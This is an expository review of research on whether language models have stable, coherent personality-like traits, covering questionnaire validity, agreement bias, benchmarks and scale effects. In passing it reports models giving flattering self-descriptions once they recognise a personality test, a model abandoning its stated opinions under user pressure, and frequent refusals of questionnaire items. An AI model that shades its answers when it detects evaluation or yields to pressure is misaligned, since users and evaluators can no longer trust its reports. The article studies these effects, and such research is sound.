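# Sources of Stable, Coherent Personality-Like Traits in Language Models

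## What a personality-like trait would be in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their users often describe them as they would an acquaintance, using words like warm, cautious, blunt or eager to please. A *personality-like trait* is a tendency of this kind that recurs in a model's answers or actions across situations. The term does not imply that the model has a mind.

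Whether models have such tendencies matters in practice. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point out that developers deliberately cultivate a character and publish specifications of it, users form expectations about how a given model will behave, and researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants. All of this assumes that a tendency seen once will still be there later, in a new conversation and when the question is reworded.

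### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this loop and temperature, the setting that controls how the software picks. At a high temperature the software picks unlikely tokens fairly often, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

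Suppose a questionnaire asks a model to rate from 1 to 5 how cautious it is, and the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. If the software samples directly from those probabilities, ten runs will produce about six 4s and four 5s, even though the model has not changed. At temperature 0 the answer should be 4 every time, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes online model services that still return different text at that setting.

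The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A model can have 7 billion of them, according to an AI-literacy page of the University of New Mexico.

Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pre-training they adjust them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a *base model*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken it to an author who can write many characters, since predicting how a forum thread continues takes some grasp of the people posting in it. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the parameters again, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. That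 yields an *instruction-tuned model*, which by default plays a helpful character, the *assistant persona*. (Marks and colleagues think this character's traits account for much of what a tuned model does.)

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) tested how models continue a chunk of text. Base models simply continued it, but instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a task and answered questions in it, summarised it or graded it, so the experimenters had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. A base model's apparent trait may therefore belong mostly to the text it is continuing, whereas a tuned model brings a default character to the text.

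### Four ways someone might try to steady a trait

Compression reduces the memory and computation a model needs. *Quantization* stores its weights in fewer bits, *pruning* sets some of them to zero, and *distillation* trains one model, often a smaller one, on another model's outputs. Compression might make traits steadier by removing fine detail while preserving the model's strongest habits. It seems about as plausible that compression would make traits less steady, because rounding errors could change any answer the model only slightly favored over another.

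Models with more parameters generally predict text and follow instructions better, so a harmless change of wording might affect their responses less.

*Step-by-step reasoning* means that the model writes out its working before it answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, treat it as something one may expect to improve consistency, and it is easy to see why: a model that works out a position first might reach the same position each time. (Then again, every fresh chain of reasons is a fresh chance to end up somewhere else.)

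The last method is to tell the model who to be. A *persona prompt* such as "You are a careful, reserved accountant" puts the same description into every input, which should make the answers more consistent.

### Traits as dispositions

A trait is a disposition, meaning how something would tend to behave under various conditions, including ones that never arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it is never dropped. A cautious model would tend to take the safer course across many risky requests, purchases and bets, so one careful answer is weak evidence that a model is cautious.

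A disposition can also produce different behavior in different situations. Sociable people, for example, go quiet at funerals. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) distinguish context that should change a model's output from context that shouldn't. An instruction to play Gandalf should change the values the model expresses, but an earlier chat about chess should not.

It is less clear what the disposition belongs to. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research proposal, uses "functional self" for a persistent cluster of values, preferences and behavioural tendencies that is distinct from the assistant persona and from any role a prompt assigns. The term makes no claim about consciousness. The proposal's author expects that either tuned models have such a self, the assistant persona has become the self, or there are only personas, one of which is the default. Questionnaires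 and behavioural tasks can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because they record outputs, which could show a regular pattern in all three cases.

### How a questionnaire turns answers into a score

Most studies use instruments from human psychology, especially questionnaires for the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers disagree about whether these questionnaires measure anything in a language model. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the 44-item Big Five Inventory, in which the respondent rates each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score for a trait is the average over its items. A model's ratings of statements about itself are its *self-report*.

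Some items are *reverse-coded*, which means that agreement counts against the trait. On a five-point scale the scorer replaces an answer *x* with 6 − *x* before averaging. Here are three invented items for caution, with the answers of two imaginary models:

| Item | Model A answers | Counts as | Model B answers | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I double-check before I act. | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I avoid risks I do not understand. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
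| I act first and think later. (reverse-coded) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Caution score** | | **4.33** | | **3.67** |

Model A scored as cautious, and its answers were consistent with one another. Model B agreed with every item. It would have scored 5 and looked more cautious than A if the reverse-coded item had been left out. Including that item lowers B's score to 3.67, which still suggests mild caution, and only the individual answers reveal that B contradicted itself.

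### What a trait has to do

A personality-like trait requires at least *repeatability*, meaning that the same question, asked in the same way, should get the same answer again. Repeatability alone guarantees little. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in an eating-disorder questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score, but the models' scores were higher than the published figures for the cases they were playing.

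*Indifference to order and wording* is a stricter requirement than repeatability. At temperature 0, a model may give the same answers every time it gets the same 44 questions in the same order, but different answers when the questions are shuffled. Tosato and colleagues tested for this with 250 random orders of the questions and 100 paraphrases of each. *Stability* means both repeatability and this indifference, so a stable trait gives the same result when someone measures it again, in another order, wording or conversation.

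*Coherence* means that different signs of a trait agree with one another, as Model A's answers do. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the idea into a number. It starts from human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on 464 traits, in which related traits go together: people who rate a character as introverted often rate it as reserved too, while extroverted characters are more likely to get high marks for playfulness. A regression based on this pattern then predicts each of a model's self-ratings from the other 463. If *x* is the list of actual self-ratings and *x̂* the list of predicted ones, the model's consistency index is

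*C* = corr(*x*, *x̂*).

A high *C* means that the ratings are related to one another as they are in human descriptions of characters. Contradictory or noisy ratings lower it. Because *C* is measured against human descriptions, an orderly profile that doesn't resemble them would also score badly.

Model B is stable without being coherent, and some real models behave similarly. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, and five of them each gave every item the same rating. They therefore rated "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" the same, although agreeing with the first indicates high neuroticism and agreeing with the second indicates low neuroticism. Retesting would not reveal this incoherence if a model kept giving the same rating.

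The same distinction applies to a model's identity, its account of what it is. If a prompt describes a model as forgetting every conversation and also as treasuring its memories of past users, the model may repeat both claims for as long as the prompt stays in place. Its identity would then be stable but incoherent. Another model might come across as bookish, reserved and careful in one conversation and as outgoing and reckless in the next. Its identity would be unstable, even if it were coherent within each conversation. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the other, since a persona prompt could in principle make a contradictory description as stable as a sensible one.

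*Predictive validity* is how well a trait score predicts what the model does in a task. A model might rate itself 5 for caution on every run, whatever the order of the questions, and strongly disagree with the reverse-coded items. But in a card game where each card turned over may win or lose points, the same model might keep turning cards long after a sensible player would have stopped. Its self-report would then be stable and coherent but a poor predictor of how it gambles.

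Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, made this kind of comparison with 11 models and four tasks, one of them a card game. They ran each model about 54 times, varying the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input), and correlated the self-ratings with the behaviour across runs. A correlation of 0 means that the self-ratings don't help predict the behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. On the three tasks that involve deliberate choice, the best Big Five correlations were 0.06 to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Even in humans, broad traits rarely predict a specific behaviour at much above 0.20, so there was no reason to expect a large correlation. The models' statements about what they intended to do in the card game were better predictors, with a correlation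 of 0.22, when they were in the same conversation as the game.

A correlation between self-ratings and behavior can't be calculated for a model that rates itself 5 on every run, like the imaginary gambler above, because its ratings don't vary. One could only compare its rating with its behavior directly.

A model's self-description and behavior can also diverge within a single conversation. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character with pronounced traits rated themselves about the same at turn 18 as at turn 6, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the character fell.

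### What an average can hide

Studies often report a trait score averaged over many answers, and this average can stay steady while the individual answers vary. Suppose a model answers three caution items on a five-point scale. Its first two answers are 5 and 3 on one run, 3 and 5 on the next, and keep alternating, while its third always counts as 4. The caution score is 4.0 every time, even though two of the three answers change by two points between runs. The *question-level standard deviation* measures how far the answers to one item typically lie from that item's average across runs. Here it is 1 for each of the first two items and 0 for the third. Tosato and colleagues compute it alongside the trait averages.

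Averages over a group have the same weakness. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) points out that if benevolence rises in half of a population and falls in the other half, the mean may not change, whereas a comparison of ranks reveals the change. *Rank-order stability* is the degree to which the members of a group keep their order on a trait, so that the most agreeable of several characters stays the most agreeable. Suppose a model plays a nurse, a judge and a smuggler, who score 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 on agreeableness after a chat about poetry, and 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 after a chat about chess. The average is 3.5 both times, but the rank correlation is −1 because the order has reversed. If all three scores had instead dropped by one point, the rank correlation would have been 1, so this measure misses a drift that affects every member of the group equally.

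Kovač and colleagues applied the idea to personal values such as tradition and benevolence. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, hold a short conversation on each of five topics and then answer a 40-item values questionnaire. For each value, they correlated the characters' rank order between every pair of topics, then averaged the results. They also measured *ipsative* stability, which is whether one individual's priorities stay in the same order, such as whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. With no persona prompt, every tuned model was more stable on this second measure than its base version.

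The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored only 0.43 for keeping the Tolkien characters in the same rank order. Without a character to play, it ranked its own ten values more consistently, with a correlation of 0.84. These models date from early 2024 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a model can have fairly steady priorities by default and still fail to keep sixty assigned characters in a steady order.

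## Whether human personality tests measure anything in a language model

A stable trait score may still not measure the trait it is named after. Psychologists check for this problem before using a questionnaire on a new group of people. Many researchers skipped that step when they began giving the same questionnaires to language models, and the questionnaires have mostly failed the checks done since.

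### Two questionnaires for people

The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) works the same way as the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), but has 27 statements about three socially undesirable traits: Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people), narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness with little empathy). To test a model, an experimenter prompts it with a statement and the answer options, then records the number it outputs.

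Language models sometimes refuse to answer test items, which leaves nothing to score. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave both questionnaires to GPT-3.5 and seven small open models. The models refused about half of the items when they could answer freely (54% on the BFI, 46% on the SD-3) and more than a quarter when they had to pick from a list. Reversing the list, so that it began with "very disagree" instead of "very agree", changed about 62% of the BFI answers and two thirds of the SD-3 answers. A psychologist would probably discard a human respondent's answers if they changed this much.

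### The validity objection

Suppose a newer model answers every item and ignores the layout. Its score might still be meaningless, for reasons that Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, set out in detail. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A questionnaire records answers, and a trait is something a psychologist infers from them. The inference needs a measurement model. A simple one is *X* = *λW* + *ε*, where *W* stands for the traits, *X* for the answers, *λ* for how strongly each item reflects each trait, and *ε* for everything else that affects the answers.
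2. Psychologists worked out this model from human answers. In people, the items on sociability rise and fall together, reverse-coded items move the opposite way, and the whole set sorts fairly cleanly into five groups.
3. The test carries over to a new population only if the same level of a trait produces the same pattern of answers there. This property is *measurement invariance*. In symbols, *F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*): once we know someone's trait level *w*, learning which group *v* they belong to should not change the distribution of answers *x* that we expect.
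4. Language models' answers follow a different pattern.
5. So a model's score does not mean what the same score would mean for a person.

The conclusion is compatible with models having no human-like traits or having traits that these items don't detect. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines the more basic question of whether models' test responses meet six defining characteristics of personality. Most of the experiments since 2023 bear on premise 4.

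### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Sühr and colleagues first gave 50 Big Five items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken the test online. They flipped the scores on the reverse-coded items, so that "strongly agree" counted as 1 instead of 5, and subtracted the average on those items from the average on the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. The human average was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, far outside the normal human range. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but not high enough to rule out chance.

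Meyer and colleagues later used the same idea to separate trait from bias. Let *F* be a respondent's average raw rating on the ordinary items and *R* the average raw rating on the reverse-coded ones. On a five-point scale,

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2  and  bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3.

Model B, the imaginary model that rated all three caution items 5, had an ordinary caution score of 3.67. These formulas give it a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 2, the maximum. It had looked mildly cautious only because two of the three items were ordinary. Model A gets a trait estimate of 4.25 and a bias of 0.25.

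Differences in the trait between respondents move *F* and *R* in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. Depending on the trait, the correlation between the two averages was −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.61 to +0.81 among Meyer and colleagues' 56 models. If the correlation is *ρ*, bias accounts for a share (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents. For neuroticism, that share is 9% in people and 84% in models.

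Sühr and colleagues suggested that models agree too much because the people who rated their replies during training liked agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, since some of the 56 models leaned towards the low end of the scale.

The 84% figure describes differences *between* models, so it could be high even if every model had a real trait. If developers had all trained their models towards the same character, the models' traits would differ little and bias would account for most of the differences. But we would then expect the trait estimates to bunch together at the agreeable, calm ends of the scales, and they bunched near the midpoints. This explanation is more plausible for the ten proprietary models, whose bias was about half that of the open ones, though still above that of the average person.

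### The missing five factors

Another part of Premise 2 is that human answers sort into five groups. Testing this requires respondents who differ from one another, but without a persona, most of a single model's answers barely changed from run to run. Sühr and colleagues therefore gave each model 100 short personas (one was a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day) and treated the results as answers from 100 respondents to the BFI-2, a 60-item update of the BFI. None of the three models' answers sorted cleanly into the five groups. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-coded items.

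The formal fit statistics are less one-sided than this suggests. A common one, the comparative fit index, should reach 0.95. When the researchers assumed a single factor behind each trait, both GPT-4 (0.78 at best) and people (0.79) fell short. When they split each trait into three narrower parts, as the test's designers do, the human score rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. Adding a factor for agreement bias brings the human data to about the accepted level, but with that factor the calculation did not converge for any of the language models.

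I would put less weight on the persona part of this evidence than on the agreement bias.

A persona that mentions yoga and a marketing job gives a model little information for answering an item about anxiety, so the missing factors may partly result from sparse persona descriptions.

Later studies reached similar results with other methods. *Personality Without Persons?* treated 244 models from 49 families as the respondents. Four of the five traits merged, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Rewriting items for models, as Tosato and colleagues also did, made the content more suitable but did not restore the trait structure found in people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared newer models with human survey data. In people, correlations between items on the same trait were about 0.20 higher than correlations between items on different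 traits. In the models with usable data, this difference ranged from −0.09 to 0.07. Qwen contradicted itself on opposing statements at a rate of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for people.

Some results, however, suggest that human personality tests do measure something in language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an evaluation in which 8 of 18 models showed high reliability and validity. *MindShift* (2025) defends the use of the MMPI, a clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for careless or contradictory answers. When the experimenters prompted large Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models towards or away from a trait, the scores moved in the intended direction at least 95% of the time. Models that passed the inconsistency check also had good values of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the answers on a scale rise and fall together.

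The prompting result shows that these models connect the items with the right traits, but not that an unprompted score reflects how the model tends to act. Alpha is also easy to misread. In Sühr and colleagues' data, GPT-4's alpha was at least 0.90, above the human 0.87, even though the factor model behind the statistic did not fit. Meyer and colleagues found that a uniform bias can produce a misleadingly high alpha by making all the answers move together. Across their models, alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with few or no reverse-coded items, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced tests. Screening out models that contradict themselves is still sensible, and balanced items make it possible.

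### Flattering answers

Balanced items don't help if a model answers as an admirable person would. Such a model would agree that it is kind, deny that it is cruel, and appear both coherent and agreeable.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a neat way to expose this. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, started a new conversation for each batch and varied the batch size. If the answers reflected only a fixed trait, the batch size should have made no difference. GPT-4's average ratings moved a long way:

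| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every change is in the flattering direction, and the average change is 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. This is probably because models can infer the purpose of the questions when they are given several at once. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once.

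Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. Reverse-coding all the items cut the shift by about half, so agreement bias may explain part of it but not all. The models date from early 2024 or before. The larger and more recent ones generally shifted more, so the problem may persist in newer models.

This doesn't conflict with Meyer and colleagues' finding that bias outweighs trait. Their formulas count flattering answers towards the trait estimate, because a respondent who flatters itself answers an item and its reverse differently. A model might therefore pass their test and still describe itself too favorably. The obvious way to check for this is to compare the model's self-descriptions with its behavior in tasks, as *The Personality Illusion* does.

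### Models and people on the same tests

*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that used Chinese versions of the BFI-2 and the Myers-Briggs test. In the first, 60 people took both tests twice, two weeks apart, and their scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.72 to 0.93. Four models took the same tests 100 times each, and the researchers calculated the variance of each model's scores. On the BFI-2, where trait scores run from 12 to 60, DeepSeek averaged 57.9 for agreeableness with a variance of 1.7. Llama3.1-8B averaged 40.7 with a variance of 9.3, a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point per item.

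Wang and colleagues conclude that models are less stable than people, but these numbers don't establish that, because they compare retest correlations, which measure how well people keep their positions relative to one another, with the variance in a single model's scores across runs. Dividing the variance between the four models' averages by the sum of that variance and the typical variance across runs gives a rough estimate of the retest correlation the models would have as a group. Using the paper's tables, this is about 0.95 for agreeableness, against 0.76 in people, and about 0.76 for extraversion, against 0.89 in people. Four models that the researchers picked to differ in size are far too few for a firm conclusion, but on this measure they don't look clearly less stable than people.

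The average scores look suspicious because they fit two answering habits, either of which could produce steady scores. ChatGLM3-6B scored between 34 and 40 on all five traits, close to the midpoint of 36, which is where a model scores on a balanced test if it gives much the same answer to every question. DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored very high on agreeableness and conscientiousness and very low on neuroticism, as one would expect from answers that make the model look good.

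The second study changed the wording of the items. Instead of rating "I am talkative", for example, respondents judged how similar they were to a talkative person, how accurate the description was, or how often it applied. Wang and colleagues report that the models' answers were inconsistent across versions. With the frequency wording, Llama3.1-8B's average for conscientiousness rose from 35.5 to 45.8, nearly a point per item, while GPT-4o's fell from 55.1 to 48.7. In the third study, models and people played roles, and the traits the models showed depended heavily on the models' parameters. Wang and colleagues propose treating a model's traits as distributions that depend on the input, which fits the second study better than the first.

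The order of the questions has a subtler effect. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, had GPT-4o play American and Chinese-American personas and answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. He or she

 then compared two summaries of each completed questionnaire: the five average scores, and the pattern of correlations among the answers. Shuffling the questions weakened the averages by 21%, but they remained usable when the question orders differed. The correlation patterns dropped by 42% when the orders did not match. When the orders did match, the patterns recovered to 84%, better than the 76% for the averages. (The percentages appear to describe how well each summary distinguishes the two personas.)

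So the correlations carried information about the persona, but only in combination with a particular question order. This is a problem for using factor analysis to find a model's underlying traits, because factor analysis works from correlations among answers, and a structure that appears in one order might not appear in another. However, Yuan tested only one model, and only while it was playing personas.

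### Choices in place of self-ratings

Lee and colleagues built TRAIT to test models without asking them to describe themselves. They started from the 71 statements in the BFI and SD-3 and had GPT-4 expand them into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description they picked five everyday situations from a large database of commonsense knowledge, which gave 8,000 questions, or 1,000 per trait. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a question about a user who walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and wants advice. Two of the four answer options suggest solitary activities and two suggest company. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much probability the model gives to the options that express the trait, averaged over two orderings of the options. Two psychology professionals classified a sample of 200 options as high or low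 in the trait with 97.5% accuracy.

Models refused these questions about 3% of the time in free text and never in multiple choice. Rearranging the options changed about a third of the Big Five answers, roughly half the rate for the BFI. The scenarios reduced sensitivity to paraphrasing only on the dark traits, where paraphrasing the questions changed 16.8% of the answers, against 27.3% for the SD-3. On the Big Five, it changed 24.5%, slightly more than the BFI's 22.9%.

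GPT-4 and Claude scored 86 and 87 for agreeableness and no more than 11 on any of the dark traits. Tuned models as a group scored higher than base models on agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower on extraversion. In one model family, instruction tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points, and a further round of training on preferred replies added only 0.6.

The five situations for each description test coherence, and the results are weak. For agreeableness, the answers split three to two in 52% of cases, compared with the 62.5% expected from coin flips. For narcissism, all five answers matched in 61% of cases, but a model that picked the narcissistic option at random one time in ten would give five matching answers 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues rightly point out that people also adapt to situations. Still, a TRAIT score is mainly an average over many questions and a poor guide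 to the answer to any one of them.

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) uses the benchmark to study distorted answers on the dark traits, on the grounds that human tests would be unreliable if applied directly to language models.

### Behavior in place of choices

Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, drops the human traits altogether. The Model Temperament Index scores four tendencies from the text that a model writes:

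| Tendency | What the model receives | What the scoring looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | The same question in different phrasings or settings | How much the answer changes |
| Compliance | Five rounds of mounting pressure to drop an opinion | Whether the opinion reverses |
| Sociality | A task with and without a remark about an exhausted team | Extra words of care and rapport |
| Resilience | Overload, contradictions or a false premise | How much of the answer's quality survives |

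A single questionnaire score for agreeableness would hide differences in how models respond to users. Jeong tested ten open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma2 gave up its opinion on every topic, while four of the others never did. One of those four, qwen3, was also the best at following formatting instructions, so doing what the user asks and giving in to the user seem to be different things. Qwen3 was also the most likely to accept a false premise, such as the claim that Seoul is no longer South Korea's capital, while Gemma2 usually resisted false premises.

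The four scores were only weakly correlated, which Jeong takes as a sign that they measure separate things. But with nine tuned models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero, so the study could easily have missed moderate correlations.

The scoring is the larger worry. Scripts did nearly all of it by counting words and applying simple rules, and two of the measures still use the model's own ratings. The scoring guide counts a move from "remote work is more productive" to "office work has advantages" as a reversal, although a person could hold both views. The keywords for sociality include "team" and "morale", which both appear in the emotional version of the example prompt, so a model can gain points by repeating the prompt. The published reactivity scores match the change in answer length alone, to within rounding, so a model scored as "fluid" may just be one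 whose answers vary in length.

### What each instrument can and cannot show

Suppose a company wants a model that stays polite with angry customers without giving in to them. A BFI score would show how the model describes itself when the test has one particular wording and layout. Balanced items would let the company remove agreement bias, but it still couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the description is accurate.

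A high score on the SD-3 is more informative than a low one. A model that describes itself flatteringly would score low whether or not it manipulates anyone. A high score would deserve a closer look, unless the model had simply agreed with everything.

The company could use TRAIT to find out which kind of advice the model favors when given four options. It would not learn what the model does in a long argument, because every TRAIT question stands alone. MTI is closest to the company's problem because it includes five rounds of pushback. But the published profiles cover only small models in a single configuration, so the company would have to run the pushback test on its own candidates, ideally with people reading the replies.

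## Model size and the consistency of answers and preferences

In several well-known experiments, larger models rated themselves and chose between outcomes more consistently than smaller ones. But larger models usually differ in training too, and few experiments separate the effects of size and training.

### Personality scores from 8 to 540 billion parameters

A consistent respondent should get similar scores for a trait on two different questionnaires. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested language models for this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, using the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, along with 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. They later extended the test to 18 models, including GPT-4o.

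Like Sühr and colleagues, the researchers used each model to simulate many respondents, in this case 1,250. They combined 50 short self-descriptions (one includes the line "I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of listing the answer options, and used the same combinations for every test. They presented each item in a separate prompt, so question order could not affect the answers.

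They then checked whether the items for each trait rose and fell together (reliability) and whether the two questionnaires gave matching scores for the same trait (convergent validity). An extraversion score should also match the other questionnaire's extraversion score better than its scores for the other four traits (discriminant validity), and the researchers wanted an average margin of at least 0.40. Finally, the scores had to correlate with scores on the 11 other tests as they do in people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to score low on aggression.

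| Model | Training | Same-trait correlation | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | −0.02 |

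The smallest Flan-PaLM model's scores on the two questionnaires correlated above 0.80 for neuroticism but below 0.40 for openness. The larger models' correlations were higher on average and varied less from trait to trait, though most of the improvement came between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Subtracting the margin from the same-trait correlation gives the average size of the correlations with other traits, which is 0.46 at 8 billion parameters, 0.46 at 62 billion and 0.39 at 540 billion. So the larger models gave better-matched scores on the two questionnaires without separating the five traits much better.

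Instruction tuning affected reliability more than size did. Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, but averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for its tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM 62B. Serapio-García and colleagues compared six pairs of base and tuned models of the same size on all five traits, and the tuned model's questionnaires agreed better every time. Among base models, reliability didn't rise with size. Tuning also generally mattered more than size on the 11 other tests, but size mattered more for the link between agreeableness and low aggression in the PaLM models.

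However, the test may favor tuned models. Every prompt contained instructions to answer in line with a self-description and then pick an option from a scale, and tuning trains models to follow instructions. Some of the gain is probably better compliance with the test, and the scores reflect how well a model sticks to a description more than how it answers without one.

### Larger models in unusual roles

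In the 2024 workshop paper *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues gave the BFI to tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They ran each model 100 times at temperature 0, shuffling the questions each time. The models played a helpful assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk and several people with psychiatric conditions.

As assistants, larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious, and their scores varied less between runs. The other roles didn't follow this pattern. When models played a depressed person, the variance of the neuroticism score fell and then rose again as size increased. With the schizophrenia persona, it jumped at around 32 billion parameters. *LLMs and Personalities*, an abstract by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues from the same project, describes such personas as unpredictable. A second abstract with the same title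 reports that larger models were more consistent with most personas, though how much more depended heavily on the trait and the persona.

Some of the assistant's steadiness may come from the limits of the scale. If answers between 1 and 5 have an average of *m*, their variance can't exceed (5 − *m*)(*m* − 1). That is 4 when the average is 3 but only 0.76 when the average is 4.8, so a model that moves towards the flattering end of a scale has less room to vary. The larger assistants also scored higher on a "lie scale", a set of items designed to catch people who present themselves too favorably. (Even so, Tosato and colleagues later found standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales in models with more than 400 billion parameters.)

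### Preferences and cycles

A model's choices can also be consistent or contradictory. Here, saying that a model "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it picks the first more often.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse, the horse over a cloud storage account, and the cloud storage account over the kayak. These choices form a *preference cycle*. If we try to give each outcome a number *U*, its utility, so that the model always picks the higher one, the first two choices require

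*U*(kayak) > *U*(horse) > *U*(storage),

and the third requires *U*(storage) > *U*(kayak), which is impossible. If the third choice had gone the other way, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would have worked. Three pairs of outcomes can produce eight patterns of choices, and two of these are cycles, so a model that chose by flipping coins would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for cycles in the preferences of 23 chat models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had each model choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and generally repeated each prompt ten times. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

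They also fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome *x* has a utility that varies around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the kayak averages 1 and the horse 0, each with a variance of 1, the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time. After fitting these numbers to some of a model's choices, the researchers used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models, and they concluded that coherent value systems emerge with scale.

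This is good evidence that coherence rises with capability. It is weaker evidence about size, because the charts plot cycles and confidence against scores on MMLU, a knowledge exam, and better training can also raise those scores. All of the main models were chat models, so the results can't show how much of the coherence came from instruction tuning.

### When the format of the question changes

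Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, ranked the outcomes similarly when the researchers translated the questions, added typos, relabeled the options or put long software logs before the question. But the models still had to choose one of two options each time.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied the format more and found that answers shifted easily. They tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. On 180 opinion questions, reversing the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The models also rated job applicants' cover letters, and some ratings changed with the number of points on the scale (four, five or six) or with the role the prompt gave the model (hiring manager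 or career coach).

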